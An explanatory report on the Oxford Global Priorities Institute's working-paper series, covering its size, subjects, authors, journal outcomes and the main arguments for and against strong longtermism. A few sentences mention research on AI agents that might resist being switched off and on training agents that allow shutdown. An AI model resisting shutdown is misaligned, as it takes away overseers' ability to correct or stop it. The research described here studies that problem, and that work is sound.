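# The Global Priorities Institute working papers and their academic publication record

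## What was the working paper series, how large was it, and who wrote for it?

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that studied how people and institutions can do the most good with the resources they have. It opened in early 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025, and it worked in philosophy, economics and, towards the end, psychology. According to *History of GPI*, which the institute published online when it closed, it aimed both to research such questions and to get more academics to work on them. From September 2019 it published draft research articles on its website as a numbered series of working papers. The series grew to more than 110 papers, written by GPI staff and by scholars elsewhere.

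GPI called its field global priorities research, meaning academic work on how to use limited resources to do the most good. Its founding director, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, wrote in *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (2020) that the field is in principle broad, and GPI chose a few themes within it. The first was longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-run future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do. GPI put this more bluntly in its report on 2018–19, saying that the most cost-effective ways to do good lie in influencing the very far future, by lowering the risk of early human extinction or otherwise. One of the first papers, by Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, defended a stricter thesis, strong longtermism, which holds that in a wide class of decisions the best option is among the few with the best expected effects on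 the very long-run future.

In its research agenda, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) stated its core belief that an approach to the world's problems based on effectiveness would not spread widely until it had a broad base of good research behind it and more attention from academics. GPI therefore worked within a university, wrote for academics in the form they read, and ran workshops and visitor programmes to draw them in.

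### Working papers in economics and in philosophy

A working paper is a full draft of a research article, made public before or without peer review (the assessment by independent experts that comes before a journal or press accepts a manuscript). Economists rely on working papers; the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, first releases its researchers' results as discussion papers (CEPR, *The Centre for Economic Policy Research Annual Report & Consolidated Financial Statements*, 2023). Two centres at Columbia University circulate theirs "to promote discussion and comment" (CDEP-CGEG, *Working Papers Draft*). A draft can appear in several series at once. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025), which reports two experiments on whether experts choose words over numbers to persuade, is both a GPI working paper and No. 11600 in the series of the research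 network CESifo.

Such series are less common in philosophy, and GPI's first readers were unsure how to treat one. Pablo (2019), in *A bunch of new GPI papers*, posted about the first batch on a forum for effective altruism, the movement that tries to find and follow the most effective ways of doing good. A reader asked which papers had been peer reviewed, and was told that it varied and that each paper had to be looked up separately.

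### Counting the papers

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) had thirteen working papers online by the time of its report on 2018–19, when its postdoctoral researchers were all philosophers. The complete list, *All GPI working papers*, has 111 entries. The counts below treat each entry as one "listed paper" and exclude GPI's technical reports, book reviews and encyclopaedia articles, which it listed separately.

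| Year | Listed papers | Philosophy | Economics | Psychology | No author from GPI's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 2021 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 2022 | 19 | 14 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| 2023 | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2024 | 32 | 20 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 2025 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 111 | 79 | 26 | 6 | 31 |

The list has no dates, so the years in the table come from the papers' numbers, which restart each year (No. 16-2021 is the sixteenth of 2021). Where no number shows the year, it comes from the order of the list and the dates on GPI's closing page.

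In some years, a paper's number can be higher than its place on that year's list. Mogensen's *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?* (2019), on whether people may favour their own generation over later ones, is No. 5-2019 and is listed fifth, but *The evidentialist's wager* (2019), by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, is No. 12-2019 and is listed tenth. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) is No. 17-2021, although the list has only sixteen papers for that year. Barrett and Schmidt's *Longtermist political philosophy* (2022) is No. 15-2022 and is listed thirteenth, and Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) is No. 15-2023 and is listed fourteenth. In 2024 the numbers and places match. Shulman and Thornley's *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024) is No. 8 and is listed eighth, and Campos-Martins's *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*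 (2024) is No. 31 and is listed thirty-first.

Revisions explain part of the gap. In August 2021 the Global Priorities Institute (2021) announced a new version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper on strong longtermism, with a changed definition and new sections on two objections, and the paper is now listed under 2021. Christian Tarsney's paper on whether anyone can predict effects on the far future was also among the thirteen papers of 2019 and is now listed under 2022. That leaves eleven papers for 2019, but the list has ten, and the remaining difference is unexplained. If the numbering had no other gaps, GPI assigned about 120 numbers in all.

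The institute did not always replace the old version of a paper, so two titles appear on the list twice. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* came out in 2020, and a version co-written with the economist Philip Trammell followed in 2024. The economist David Rhys Bernard wrote the first version of *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*. He tested a method for predicting a programme's late effects from its early ones. It worked well over five years and poorly over ten when he applied it to Colombian cash transfers for education. A version with two co-authors followed in 2023. The list has 109 works, counting each pair once.

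The list omits at least one paper, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), which is numbered 5-2025. The newest entry on the list is No. 4-2025, *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025). Counting Thornley's paper, the series has 112 papers, or 110 different works. The paper by Thaler and colleagues is numbered 31-2025, which must be a mistake, since GPI published only a handful of papers in the months before it closed.

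The series produced between fourteen and nineteen papers a year from 2020 to 2023. Output then doubled in 2024, which accounts for 29 percent of the list.

### What the papers were about

Philosophy makes up 71 percent of the listed papers, economics 23 percent and psychology 5 percent. These figures use the Global Priorities Institute (GPI)'s own categories from its closing page, except for a few papers it didn't categorize, which are classified here by subject. Some papers could fit more than one field. For example, GPI filed the two 2025 papers by Bossert and colleagues under economics, although they deal with population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist.

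Of the 79 philosophy papers, 33 concern future generations: longtermism, population ethics, and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of humanity's future value). Another 24 are on decision theory and related areas of ethics. Many of these are about what to do when long-run effects are nearly impossible to foresee, which philosophers call cluelessness. Others are about fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any modest good that is certain. Twelve papers are on AI and digital minds, six on political philosophy, and four on consciousness and welfare.

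The economics papers are more spread out across topics, and less of the work is about the far future. Six papers are about evidence, forecasts and policymaking, five about philanthropy and the funding of public goods, and five about existential or catastrophic risk. Four are about how to weigh welfare across people and generations, three about AI and two about population. The remaining paper reports a field experiment in which 5,243 Americans in poverty were randomly assigned to receive $2,000, $500 or nothing and were followed for fifteen weeks.

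Only four of the 75 papers listed up to the end of 2023 fall under GPI's headings for AI and digital minds: one on economic growth under advanced AI, one against the idea that AI will improve itself explosively, one on whether AI agents would avoid exploitation, and one on the chance that we live in a computer simulation. In 2024 the number rose to eleven, a third of that year's papers. Elliott Thornley proved theorems about why an artificial agent might resist being switched off. Adam Bales asked whether it would be wrong to build AI systems with moral status that are willing servants. The economist Campos-Martins used joint movements in the share prices of large American AI companies to identify shocks to that industry in particular.

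All six psychology papers also date from 2024. In one, whose abstract appears in the Global Priorities Institute's *Working papers*, Lucius Caviola and colleagues ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people hold back from warning about unlikely but large risks because they fear blame if nothing happens. Another surveyed people in the United States and China on how much they would prioritise preventing human extinction. This change of direction fits the plans of Eva Vivalt, an empirical economist who succeeded Greaves as director. She had planned more empirical research, a move into psychology and more attention to AI.

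### Who wrote them

Eight philosophers, from Mogensen to Greaves in the table below, wrote or co-wrote 54 of the 111 listed papers, including two thirds of those in philosophy. Andreas Mogensen wrote or co-wrote twenty, fifteen of them without a co-author. His name appears on nineteen in the list, and the twentieth is a psychology paper on population ethics where he is included under "et al."

| Author | Listed papers | Main subjects |
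|---|---|---|
| Andreas Mogensen | 20 | Cluelessness, duties to later generations; from 2023 also consciousness and moral standing |
| Teruji Thomas | 7 | Population ethics, tiny probabilities, doomsday and simulation arguments |
| David Thorstad | 7 | Choice with limited knowledge; criticism of longtermist and AI-risk arguments |
| William MacAskill | 7 | Strong longtermism, whether the present is an unusually influential time, when to give |
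| Elliott Thornley | 6 | Population ethics; AI agents that allow shutdown |
| Hayden Wilkinson | 6 | Fanaticism, attitudes to risk, the value of the future |
| Christian Tarsney | 6 | Choice under uncertainty, the predictability of the far future |
| Hilary Greaves | 5 | Strong longtermism, the concept of existential catastrophe, moral uncertainty |
| Lucius Caviola | 5 | Psychology of large risks and of population ethics |
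| Philip Trammell | 4 | Patient giving, growth and existential risk, ethical consumption |
| Maya Eden | 3 | Discounting, population and incomes, the value of reducing existential risk |
| Antony Millner | 2 | Discounting the future, short- and long-run prediction |
| Charles I. Jones | 1 | Falling population and the end of economic growth |

Thornley has seven papers if the one missing from the list is included. Jacob Barrett and Andreas T. Schmidt wrote most of the political philosophy. They have four papers each, including two they wrote together.

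The economists' low counts reflect who was on the staff of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). Its first two full-time postdocs in economics, Loren Fryxell and Benjamin Tereick, arrived only in autumn 2020, as GPI reported a year later, and neither has a listed paper. Eden, Millner and Jones held posts at other universities and had a looser tie to GPI as research affiliates. Fifteen of the 26 economics papers have no author from GPI's staff, compared with fifteen of the 79 philosophy papers.

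Of the papers listed in the series, 31 (28 percent) have no staff author, and 25 of those have no affiliate among their authors either. These counts follow the staff and affiliate labels on GPI's closing page, except that Trammell, whom the page labels an affiliate, counts as staff because the list gives GPI as his address. The labels cover everyone who was ever on GPI's staff, so papers written before someone joined or after they left still count as staff papers. Wilkinson wrote his first listed paper, a defence of fanaticism, at the Australian National University before he joined, and Thorstad and Barrett each have one from Vanderbilt University after they left. Counting by the addresses on the list instead adds eight outside papers, for a total of 39, or 35 percent.

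Outsiders were most prominent in the middle years, writing sixteen of the 35 papers from 2021 and 2022. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) reported eight outside papers for the year from late 2020, four in economics and four in philosophy. It said that several had grown fairly directly out of contact with GPI, for example through academic visits, but did not name any of the eight. The list has eight papers without a staff author for 2021, but only three are plainly economics. The fourth may be Jacob Nebel and Orri Stefánsson's paper on the ethics of distribution, which borders on economics, or Jones's paper from late 2020.

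Some of the outside authors were already well known, among them Alan Hájek, Lara Buchak and Richard Pettigrew in philosophy and Jones and Geoffrey Heal in economics. Others were at the start of their careers. Several people with papers in the series won the Global Priorities Institute's *Prizes in Global Priorities Research* (2022). Russell won first prize for his paper on fanaticism, and Karri Heikkinen won the graduate prize in philosophy for a paper on whether strong longtermism survives if small benefits to many people cannot outweigh large harms to a few. In 2023 and 2024 the outsiders' share fell to eight of 48 papers, as GPI's own researchers, particularly Thornley, Mogensen, Bales and Bradford Saad, produced much of the new work on AI and consciousness.

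## How many of the papers were published, where, and after how long?

By December 2026, journals had published or accepted 61 of the 111 listed papers, or 55 percent. Ten more became book chapters, and one appeared at a conference. The other 39 have no known publication outside the series, though more than half of them date from 2024 or 2025 and may still be published.

### Matching drafts to publications

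These figures come from comparing the complete list of working papers with the list of publications on the Global Priorities Institute's closing page. That page lists a journal for 55 of the working papers, six of them marked as forthcoming, and a book for seven.

Later records add six journal papers. PhilPeople, a website where philosophers list their work, has three by Andreas Mogensen that GPI still described as working papers, two by Elliott Thornley and one by Harry Lloyd. There are also three more book chapters. *Longtermist institutional reform* appeared in a 2021 collection, *The Long View*, according to GPI's 2020–21 report, but is still listed as a working paper on the closing page. The other two are in *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press volume, and are missing from the closing page.

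The 61 journal papers include eight that were still forthcoming in the latest records, since journals had already accepted them. Two works appear twice on GPI's list and are counted twice here. Neither version of either work has appeared in a journal or book, so counting each work once would raise the journal share only to 56 percent.

Authors often change a paper's title before publication, so a retitled paper counts if the author and the argument match. For example, Emma Curran's *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* became *Longtermism and Aggregation*. Lloyd defends "Robust Temporalism" in his working paper, and his PhilPeople page lists a forthcoming article called *Time discounting defended*. In both abstracts, he defends the claim that closeness in time "always and without exception" strengthens certain moral duties or reasons, so the article is almost certainly a revision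 of the working paper. The least certain match is Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding expectations*, which seems to have become *Expected Value, To A Point*. Without it, the journal total would be 60.

Mogensen's long 2023 working paper on human survival is a borderline case and is not counted here as published. His chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* covers a similar subject, whether a world without humans would be worse, but GPI continued to list the working paper as unpublished, and the chapter may be a separate piece.

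The philosophy figures are more up to date than the others. The economics and psychology counts rely mostly on the closing page, so they could miss papers that journals accepted after July 2025.

| Year listed | Papers | In journals | In books | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 2020 | 14 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| 2021 | 16 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| 2022 | 19 | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| 2023 | 16 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
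| 2024 | 32 | 11 | 1 | 20 |
| 2025 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 111 | 61 | 10 | 40 |

The last column includes the conference paper, a 2024 experiment by Thornley and colleagues on training AI agents that do not resist shutdown.

The overall rate of 55 percent understates how well the series did, because a third of the papers came out in its last year and a half and have had less time to appear in a journal or book. Of the 75 papers listed up to the end of 2023, 49 (65 percent) appeared in journals, nine (12 percent) in books, and 17 (23 percent) in neither.

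GPI's publication record is close to that of much larger series in economics. Four of the best known, including those of the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States and the Centre for Economic Policy Research, released more than 28,000 papers between 2000 and 2012. By 2019, an estimated 66.5 percent had appeared in a journal and about 8 percent in a book, while the remaining quarter had no traceable publication. All of those papers had been out for at least six years by then. GPI's papers from 2019 and 2020 have been out for about as long, and 16 of the 24 (67 percent) are in journals.

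The comparison is rough because GPI's series is small and mostly philosophy, and no comparable figure for a philosophy series turned up. Retitled papers are also easy to miss. In the economics estimate, automatic matching, mainly by title, found journal versions for only about half of the papers. Searching by hand through a sample of the rest raised the estimate to two thirds.

### The journals

The 61 papers appeared in 32 journals. The last column of the table shows how many papers had no author who was ever on GPI's staff.

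| Journal | Papers | Without a staff author |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical Studies | 7 | 0 |
| Noûs | 5 | 1 |
| Philosophy and Phenomenological Research | 5 | 1 |
| Philosophers' Imprint | 3 | 1 |
| Australasian Journal of Philosophy; Ergo; The Philosophical Quarterly; Synthese | 3 each | 0 |
| The Monist; Philosophy & Public Affairs; Utilitas | 2 each | 1 each |
| Ethics; The Journal of Philosophy | 2 each | 0 |
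| Economics & Philosophy; Mind; Politics, Philosophy & Economics; Public Affairs Quarterly | 1 each | 1 each |
| Analysis; Analytic Philosophy; Erkenntnis; Journal of Moral Philosophy | 1 each | 0 |
| American Economic Review; Econometrica; Journal of Political Economy | 1 each | 1 each |
| American Economic Journal: Microeconomics; Climatic Change; Journal of Development Economics; Journal of Economic Literature; Journal of Mathematical Economics | 1 each | 1 each |
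| Annual Review of Economics; Cognition; Social Choice and Welfare | 1 each | 0 |

Philosophy had the highest publication rate, with 50 of its 79 papers (63 percent) in journals. Twelve of them are in Ethics, Noûs, Mind, The Journal of Philosophy or Philosophy & Public Affairs, which are among the most selective journals in the field. Ethics published Hayden Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism and David Thorstad's paper on mistakes in calculating the value of reducing existential risk. The Journal of Philosophy published *The evidentialist's wager* and Mogensen's *The Weight of Suffering*. The only paper in Mind is by Leora Urim Sung, who had no GPI post and was apparently a student at University College London when GPI listed it.

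Philosophical Studies published more of the series than any other journal. Three of its seven papers are about AI.

The philosophy record leans heavily on a few people. Mogensen wrote or co-wrote 15 of the 61 journal papers, a quarter of the total.

*Population ethical intuitions* is the only psychology paper published in a journal. It appeared in *Cognition* in 2022, two years before GPI added it to the series. The closing page gives no journal for the other five psychology papers.

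### Who wrote the economics papers in leading journals

Ten of the 26 economics papers are in journals. Three of these are in the American Economic Review, Econometrica and the Journal of Political Economy, which economists usually count among the five most prestigious journals in their field. None of the three has an author from GPI's staff:

- Charles Jones of Stanford published *The End of Economic Growth?* in the American Economic Review in 2022.
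- Maya Eden, then at Brandeis University, published a paper on the social discount rate (the rate at which a government marks down future benefits) in Econometrica in 2023.
- Bård Harstad of the University of Oslo published *The Conservation Multiplier* in the Journal of Political Economy in 2023.

Jones and Eden were research affiliates of GPI, and Harstad had no listed tie to it. The next most prominent placements also went to an affiliate, Antony Millner, who published a paper with Geoffrey Heal of Columbia University in the Journal of Economic Literature and one with Daniel Heyen in the American Economic Journal: Microeconomics.

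Eight of the ten economics papers in journals have no staff author. The exceptions are a paper in Social Choice and Welfare on funding public goods, which Luis Mota Freitas co-wrote, and a survey of economic growth under advanced AI by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, which was forthcoming in the Annual Review of Economics when GPI closed. In philosophy, 40 of the 50 journal papers have at least one staff author.

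This is partly because GPI built up its economics team late, and six of the eleven economics papers with a staff author date from 2024 or 2025. Staff economists also published good work that never appeared in the series. For instance, Eva Vivalt had papers in the Journal of the European Economic Association and the Journal of Development Economics, and Mattie Toma had one in the Journal of Public Economics. The closing page mixes such articles with the working papers, so it is a poor guide to the series.

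GPI therefore deserves credit in philosophy for funding much of the research, and in economics mainly for attracting established scholars to a young series and giving their papers a new audience. Jones also gave GPI's annual lecture in economics in 2020–21. Eden's paper may be one of those that grew out of contact with GPI, but nothing in GPI's published records suggests that it contributed to the writing of Jones's or Harstad's.

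### From draft to print

The median gap between listing and publication is two years for the 53 journal papers with a publication year. Twenty-four came out by the end of the year after GPI listed them, 19 took two years, and ten took three to five. The median is also two years for papers listed up to 2022, so the recent papers do not distort it. These gaps are differences between calendar years, so "two years" can mean anything from just over one year to almost three.

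The working-paper date doesn't always mark a new draft, either. GPI's page for Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* (2024), on whether it matters morally that extra people come to exist, already lists it as forthcoming in Ergo, which published it in 2026. Tarsney's paper on predicting the far future seems to have taken one year to be published, from 2022 to 2023, but a version of it was online in 2019.

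Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* was among the first papers in the series in 2019, and The Philosophical Quarterly published it in 2021. Some of his other papers were published faster. Utilitas published *Meaning, medicine and merit*, on rationing health care, in the same year that GPI listed it, and *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* (2024) was in Philosophical Studies by 2025.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, took longer. Judging by its place on the list, it is No. 7-2021, and Noûs published it in 2024. Three years is slow for this series but not exceptional. Jeffrey Russell's paper on fanaticism also took from 2021 to 2024 to appear in Noûs. If the match is right, Tarsney's *Exceeding expectations* took the longest of any journal paper, from 2020 to 2025.

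The best-known paper in the series, *The case for strong longtermism* by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, appeared as a book chapter, not in a journal. The first version came out in 2019 and a substantial revision in 2021. The final version was published in *Essays on Longtermism* on 2 September 2025, six years after the first and about a month after GPI closed. A shorter statement of the case, which Thornley lists among his publications, appeared in 2021 as a chapter of *The Long View*.

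*Essays on Longtermism* was a GPI project. According to GPI, by late 2021 Oxford University Press had accepted the proposal and authors had promised 33 chapters, 29 of them by people outside GPI. The finished book has an introduction and 30 chapters, runs to 608 pages, and is free to read. The University of Oxford funded it, according to the book's library record.

Six of the 30 chapters began as listed papers. Besides Greaves and MacAskill's, they include Shulman and Thornley's on government spending against catastrophes and Barrett and Schmidt's agenda for political philosophy. The volume went through peer review, but its three editors (Greaves, Jacob Barrett and Thorstad) had all worked at GPI, and Greaves was an author of two of the six chapters. Publication in the book is therefore less independent evidence of a paper's quality than publication in a journal with no connection to GPI.

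GPI still listed Mogensen's *Staking our future* (2019) as a working paper when the institute closed, and no journal or book version has turned up since. The paper asks whether the huge stakes of the far future create a duty to put it first.

### The 2020–21 papers, five years on

GPI rarely published figures on papers at each stage of publication, but it did for the year from late 2020. Its researchers produced seven new working papers, submitted seven papers to leading journals and had two accepted. These may not be the same papers, and journals often take many months to decide, so the figures don't give an acceptance rate.

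GPI admitted that it had only crude measures of its progress, such as the number of papers published, whatever their quality or importance. It began developing better measures in 2021 but paused this work when its research manager resigned.

The appendix to the same report describes eight papers, one more than the total in the text, perhaps because one of them was already a book chapter. Their later histories give a better picture than the figures for a single year:

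| Paper | Outcome |
|---|---|
| *Tough enough?* | Synthese, 2022 |
| *Simulation expectation* | Erkenntnis, 2024 |
| *Moral uncertainty and public justification* | Philosophers' Imprint, 2024 |
| *The scope of longtermism* | Australasian Journal of Philosophy, forthcoming in 2025 |
| *Longtermist institutional reform* | Chapter in *The Long View*, 2021 |
| *Doomsday and objective chance* | No publication found |
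| *Do not go gentle* | No publication found |
| *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* | No publication found |

Four of the eight reached journals, then, and only one of those did so within two years.

A paper may remain unpublished because its author has given up on it, has used parts of it elsewhere or is still trying to publish it, and it is hard to know which. Thomas's *Doomsday and objective chance* and Wilkinson's *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* were both still listed as manuscripts on PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers, in early 2025. Saad's website still lists *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, which he wrote with Michael Dale, as a working paper.

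Unusually, Thorstad has publicly explained some of his rejections. In a post on an effective altruism forum, he wrote that when leading journals reject his papers criticising the movement's ideas, the most common reason is that editors or referees think the ideas too weak to be worth criticising. For example, an editor at the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science rejected his paper on theorems that supposedly show AI systems will seek power, complaining that the arguments he examined were "all over the place". This is one author's account, and it does not fit all of his work, since Ethics and Philosophy & Public Affairs both published his criticisms of arguments about existential risk. In June 2026 he released a new draft, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), which may be a reworked version of the rejected paper.

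## What do the best-known papers argue about the long-run future?

GPI's working paper series includes both the fullest defence of strong longtermism and several of the most careful criticisms of it. The critics were often colleagues of the defenders, and most of the critics accepted much of the argument but disputed one step.

### The case for strong longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that, in the most important decisions people face today, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They also argue that people have a duty to choose such an option. They define the far future as everything from roughly a century from now onward. The decisions they have in mind are how a society or a person spends money that could go to any cause, and which career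 a person chooses.

To support the claim about value, Greaves and MacAskill need to show only that the best far-future benefits are many times larger than the best near-term ones. For example, if the best available near-term benefit is 1 and the best far-future benefit that does no near-term harm is 100, an option worth at least 90 overall can get at most 1 from the near term, so at least 89 must come from the far future.

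"The Case for Strong Longtermism" uses malaria bednets as its near-term benchmark. They save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For the far future, the paper multiplies the expected number of future people by the change in the probability that those people will exist. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, some 10¹⁴ people are still to come. If humanity fills the Milky Way, the number is 10³⁶ or more, and even a 0.01% chance of that adds 10³² to the expected total. The paper's main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives. It also uses a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, which excludes space settlement and conscious digital beings.

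Greaves and MacAskill argue that some states of the world last, in response to the objection that the effects of any action fade over time. Humanity will not evolve again after extinction, so an action that makes extinction slightly less likely changes the prospects for the entire future.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century at 0.1% or more, and assumes that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. At 0.1%, that spending would lower the risk by one in 100,000, or by one in a trillion for each $100. Multiplying that by 10²⁴ expected future lives gives a trillion lives per $100.

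| Lives gained per $100 | Main estimate | Low estimate | Restricted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Health systems that can stop pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, only AI work beats bednets, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence supports the AI figures. They reply that a sceptic would have to assume very low values for every input to reject the result. For example, if there will be 10¹⁴ future people, the risk from AI is 0.001%, and each $1 billion cuts that risk by 0.001%, then $100 would save only 0.001 lives in expectation. They find these assumptions unreasonable when combined but accept that others may not.

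The argument also requires welfare to count equally whenever it occurs. Even a modest discount on future welfare, just because it comes later, would defeat the argument. The argument depends less on the view that extinction is bad because it prevents happy people from existing. In the AI scenarios, a large population may exist either way, under better or worse conditions, so readers who reject that view still have a reason to care about the outcome.

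### From the best option to a duty

People are not always obliged to choose the best option, because it may violate someone's rights or require too great a personal sacrifice. Greaves and MacAskill argue that one ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, no serious moral prohibition rules it out and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They think decisions about charitable giving and careers usually meet these conditions.

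Mogensen accepts the claim about value but disputes this step as it stood in the 2019 draft. He begins with a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is getting painful shocks, but rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match. Many people think we should rescue him however many viewers are watching. Yet if small pleasures add up, letting the match continue is the better outcome when the audience is large enough. We can then have no duty to do what is best, however much value is at stake.

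Mogensen does not think this case settles the matter for the far future. One could extend it to small chances of large benefits by holding that one certain rescue always outranks a tiny chance of rescue for each of many people. But that view would require saving one patient before vaccinating billions, a conclusion Mogensen rejects.

Mogensen's main argument concerns the non-identity problem, which arises because almost any action that changes the far future also changes which people will exist in it. He imagines Hiroko, who can conceive now and have a blind child, or wait a year and have a different child who can see. He assumes for the example that blindness lowers welfare, so waiting would be better, but he doubts that she must wait. She may have a blind child rather than no child, and she may have no child rather than a sighted one. Mogensen argues that anyone who says she may not choose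 the blind child over the sighted one must explain why, and he finds none of the usual explanations convincing.

The stakes in Hiroko's case are small, but Mogensen argues that if she may make this choice once, she may make it repeatedly, and the total difference in value then grows without limit. He suggests that the happiness of a possible person gives us a reason that can justify creating that person but never require it. If so, a happier far future could be vastly better without anyone having a duty to bring it about.

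Greaves and MacAskill reply in the 2021 version by pointing to climate change. Most of its expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If that removed the duty to protect them, governments would have little welfare-based obligation to act. This is a real problem for only some versions of Mogensen's view. In another version he considers, we must avoid creating lives that are not worth living. That version would keep a duty to prevent the most terrible futures and drop only the duty to make good futures better.

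According to the abstracts on the Global Priorities Institute's list, Theron Pummer defends a view much like Mogensen's, in which suffering gives us a duty not to create a life, while happiness only permits us to create one. Elliott Thornley argues against every view on which people may create happy lives but never have to.

### Can anyone predict effects that far ahead?

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney leaves ethics aside and asks whether our influence fades faster than the future grows. He compares spending $1 million on public health programmes in poor countries, which would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on research that lowers the risk of existential catastrophe. He deliberately picks pessimistic numbers for the research, assuming that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise its chance of surviving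 that period by only one percentage point. On that assumption, the labour that $1 million can buy raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

He then allows for later events that would cancel the benefit. A civilisation that survives the next thousand years may perish soon afterwards, or another intelligent species might have replaced humanity anyway. If such events happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The expected benefit is

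2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × ∫ V(t) e^(−rt) dt,

where V(t) is the value that a civilisation adds per year at time t. The integral adds up those yearly values, each shrunk by the chance that something has already cancelled the benefit.

If humanity stays on Earth, V(t) is constant, and Tarsney sets it at 6 billion years of healthy life per year. The $1 million then buys an expected 0.00012 healthy years for every year the benefit lasts. To match the health programmes, the benefit would have to last about 83 million years on average, so r, the yearly chance that something ends it, must be below 0.000000012. Tarsney calls this extremely demanding, because the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth could by itself exceed that limit.

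The result is quite different if humanity spreads through space. Tarsney supposes that it settles new stars in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people per star. The volume it occupies, and roughly the value it produces, then grows with the cube of time. The exponential decline eventually outweighs this growth, but a great deal of value can build up first. The research does more good than the health programmes if r, the yearly rate of cancelling events, is below about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. Below that level, a further tenfold fall in r can raise the benefit ten thousandfold.

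Tarsney does not claim to know r, and this uncertainty favours longtermism. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is as low as one in a million. If both are true, the research is worth about 47 million times as much as the health programmes. The chance of both is one in a million, so the research is still worth about 47 times as much in expectation.

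Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism holds for anyone willing to maximise expected value, though it may depend on scenarios with minuscule probabilities. He also suspects that longtermists should think more in thousands or millions of years than in billions or trillions. He admits that his probabilities are judgements. When he added small chances of much faster ships and of vast computers running happy minds around each star, the longtermist option's advantage rose to 160 billion times. One reviewer thought the chance of those additions might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, in which case they would add almost nothing to the advantage.

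### Why high risk can weaken the case

Many longtermists think the risk of extinction is high. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that if the risk is this high, reducing it is less valuable, because a civilisation that survives this century will probably meet disaster soon afterwards. He accepts expected value reasoning and measures good by total welfare, so that longtermists cannot dismiss the argument by rejecting his ethics.

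His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives each century that humanity survives the same value, v, and the same extinction risk, r. With r at 20%, the chance of surviving this century is 0.8, the chance of surviving the next one too is 0.64, and so on. The expected value of the future is

0.8v + 0.64v + 0.512v + … = v(1 − r)/r = 4v.

Now suppose that this century's risk falls from 20% to 18% and later risks stay the same. The chance of surviving this century rises to 0.82, and every later term rises in proportion, so the total becomes 0.82v/0.2, or 4.1v. Removing a tenth of this century's risk adds only 0.1v, a tenth of one century's value, and removing all of it would add only v.

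The starting level of risk does not affect this result. A cut from 2% to 1.8% also gains 0.1v. If we compare equal cuts in percentage points, pessimism about risk lowers the gain. Going from 20% to 19% gains 0.05v, while going from 2% to 1% gains 0.5v.

Thorstad then changes the assumptions to see what could rescue the case. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth, except in the fourth row, which shows the gain from cutting every century's risk by a tenth.

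| Assumption | Gain |
|---|---|
| Every century has the same value | 0.1v |
| Value grows in proportion to time | 0.5v |
| Value grows with the square of time | 4.5v |
| Risk falls by a tenth in every century, with constant value | 0.56v |
| Risk drops to 0.1% after 2 centuries | 16v |
| Risk drops to 0.1% after 10 centuries | 2.8v |
| Risk drops to 0.1% after 20 centuries | 0.4v |

(For the drop after two centuries, Thorstad's text puts the gain at 160 centuries of human life, but his formula and his own table give 16.)

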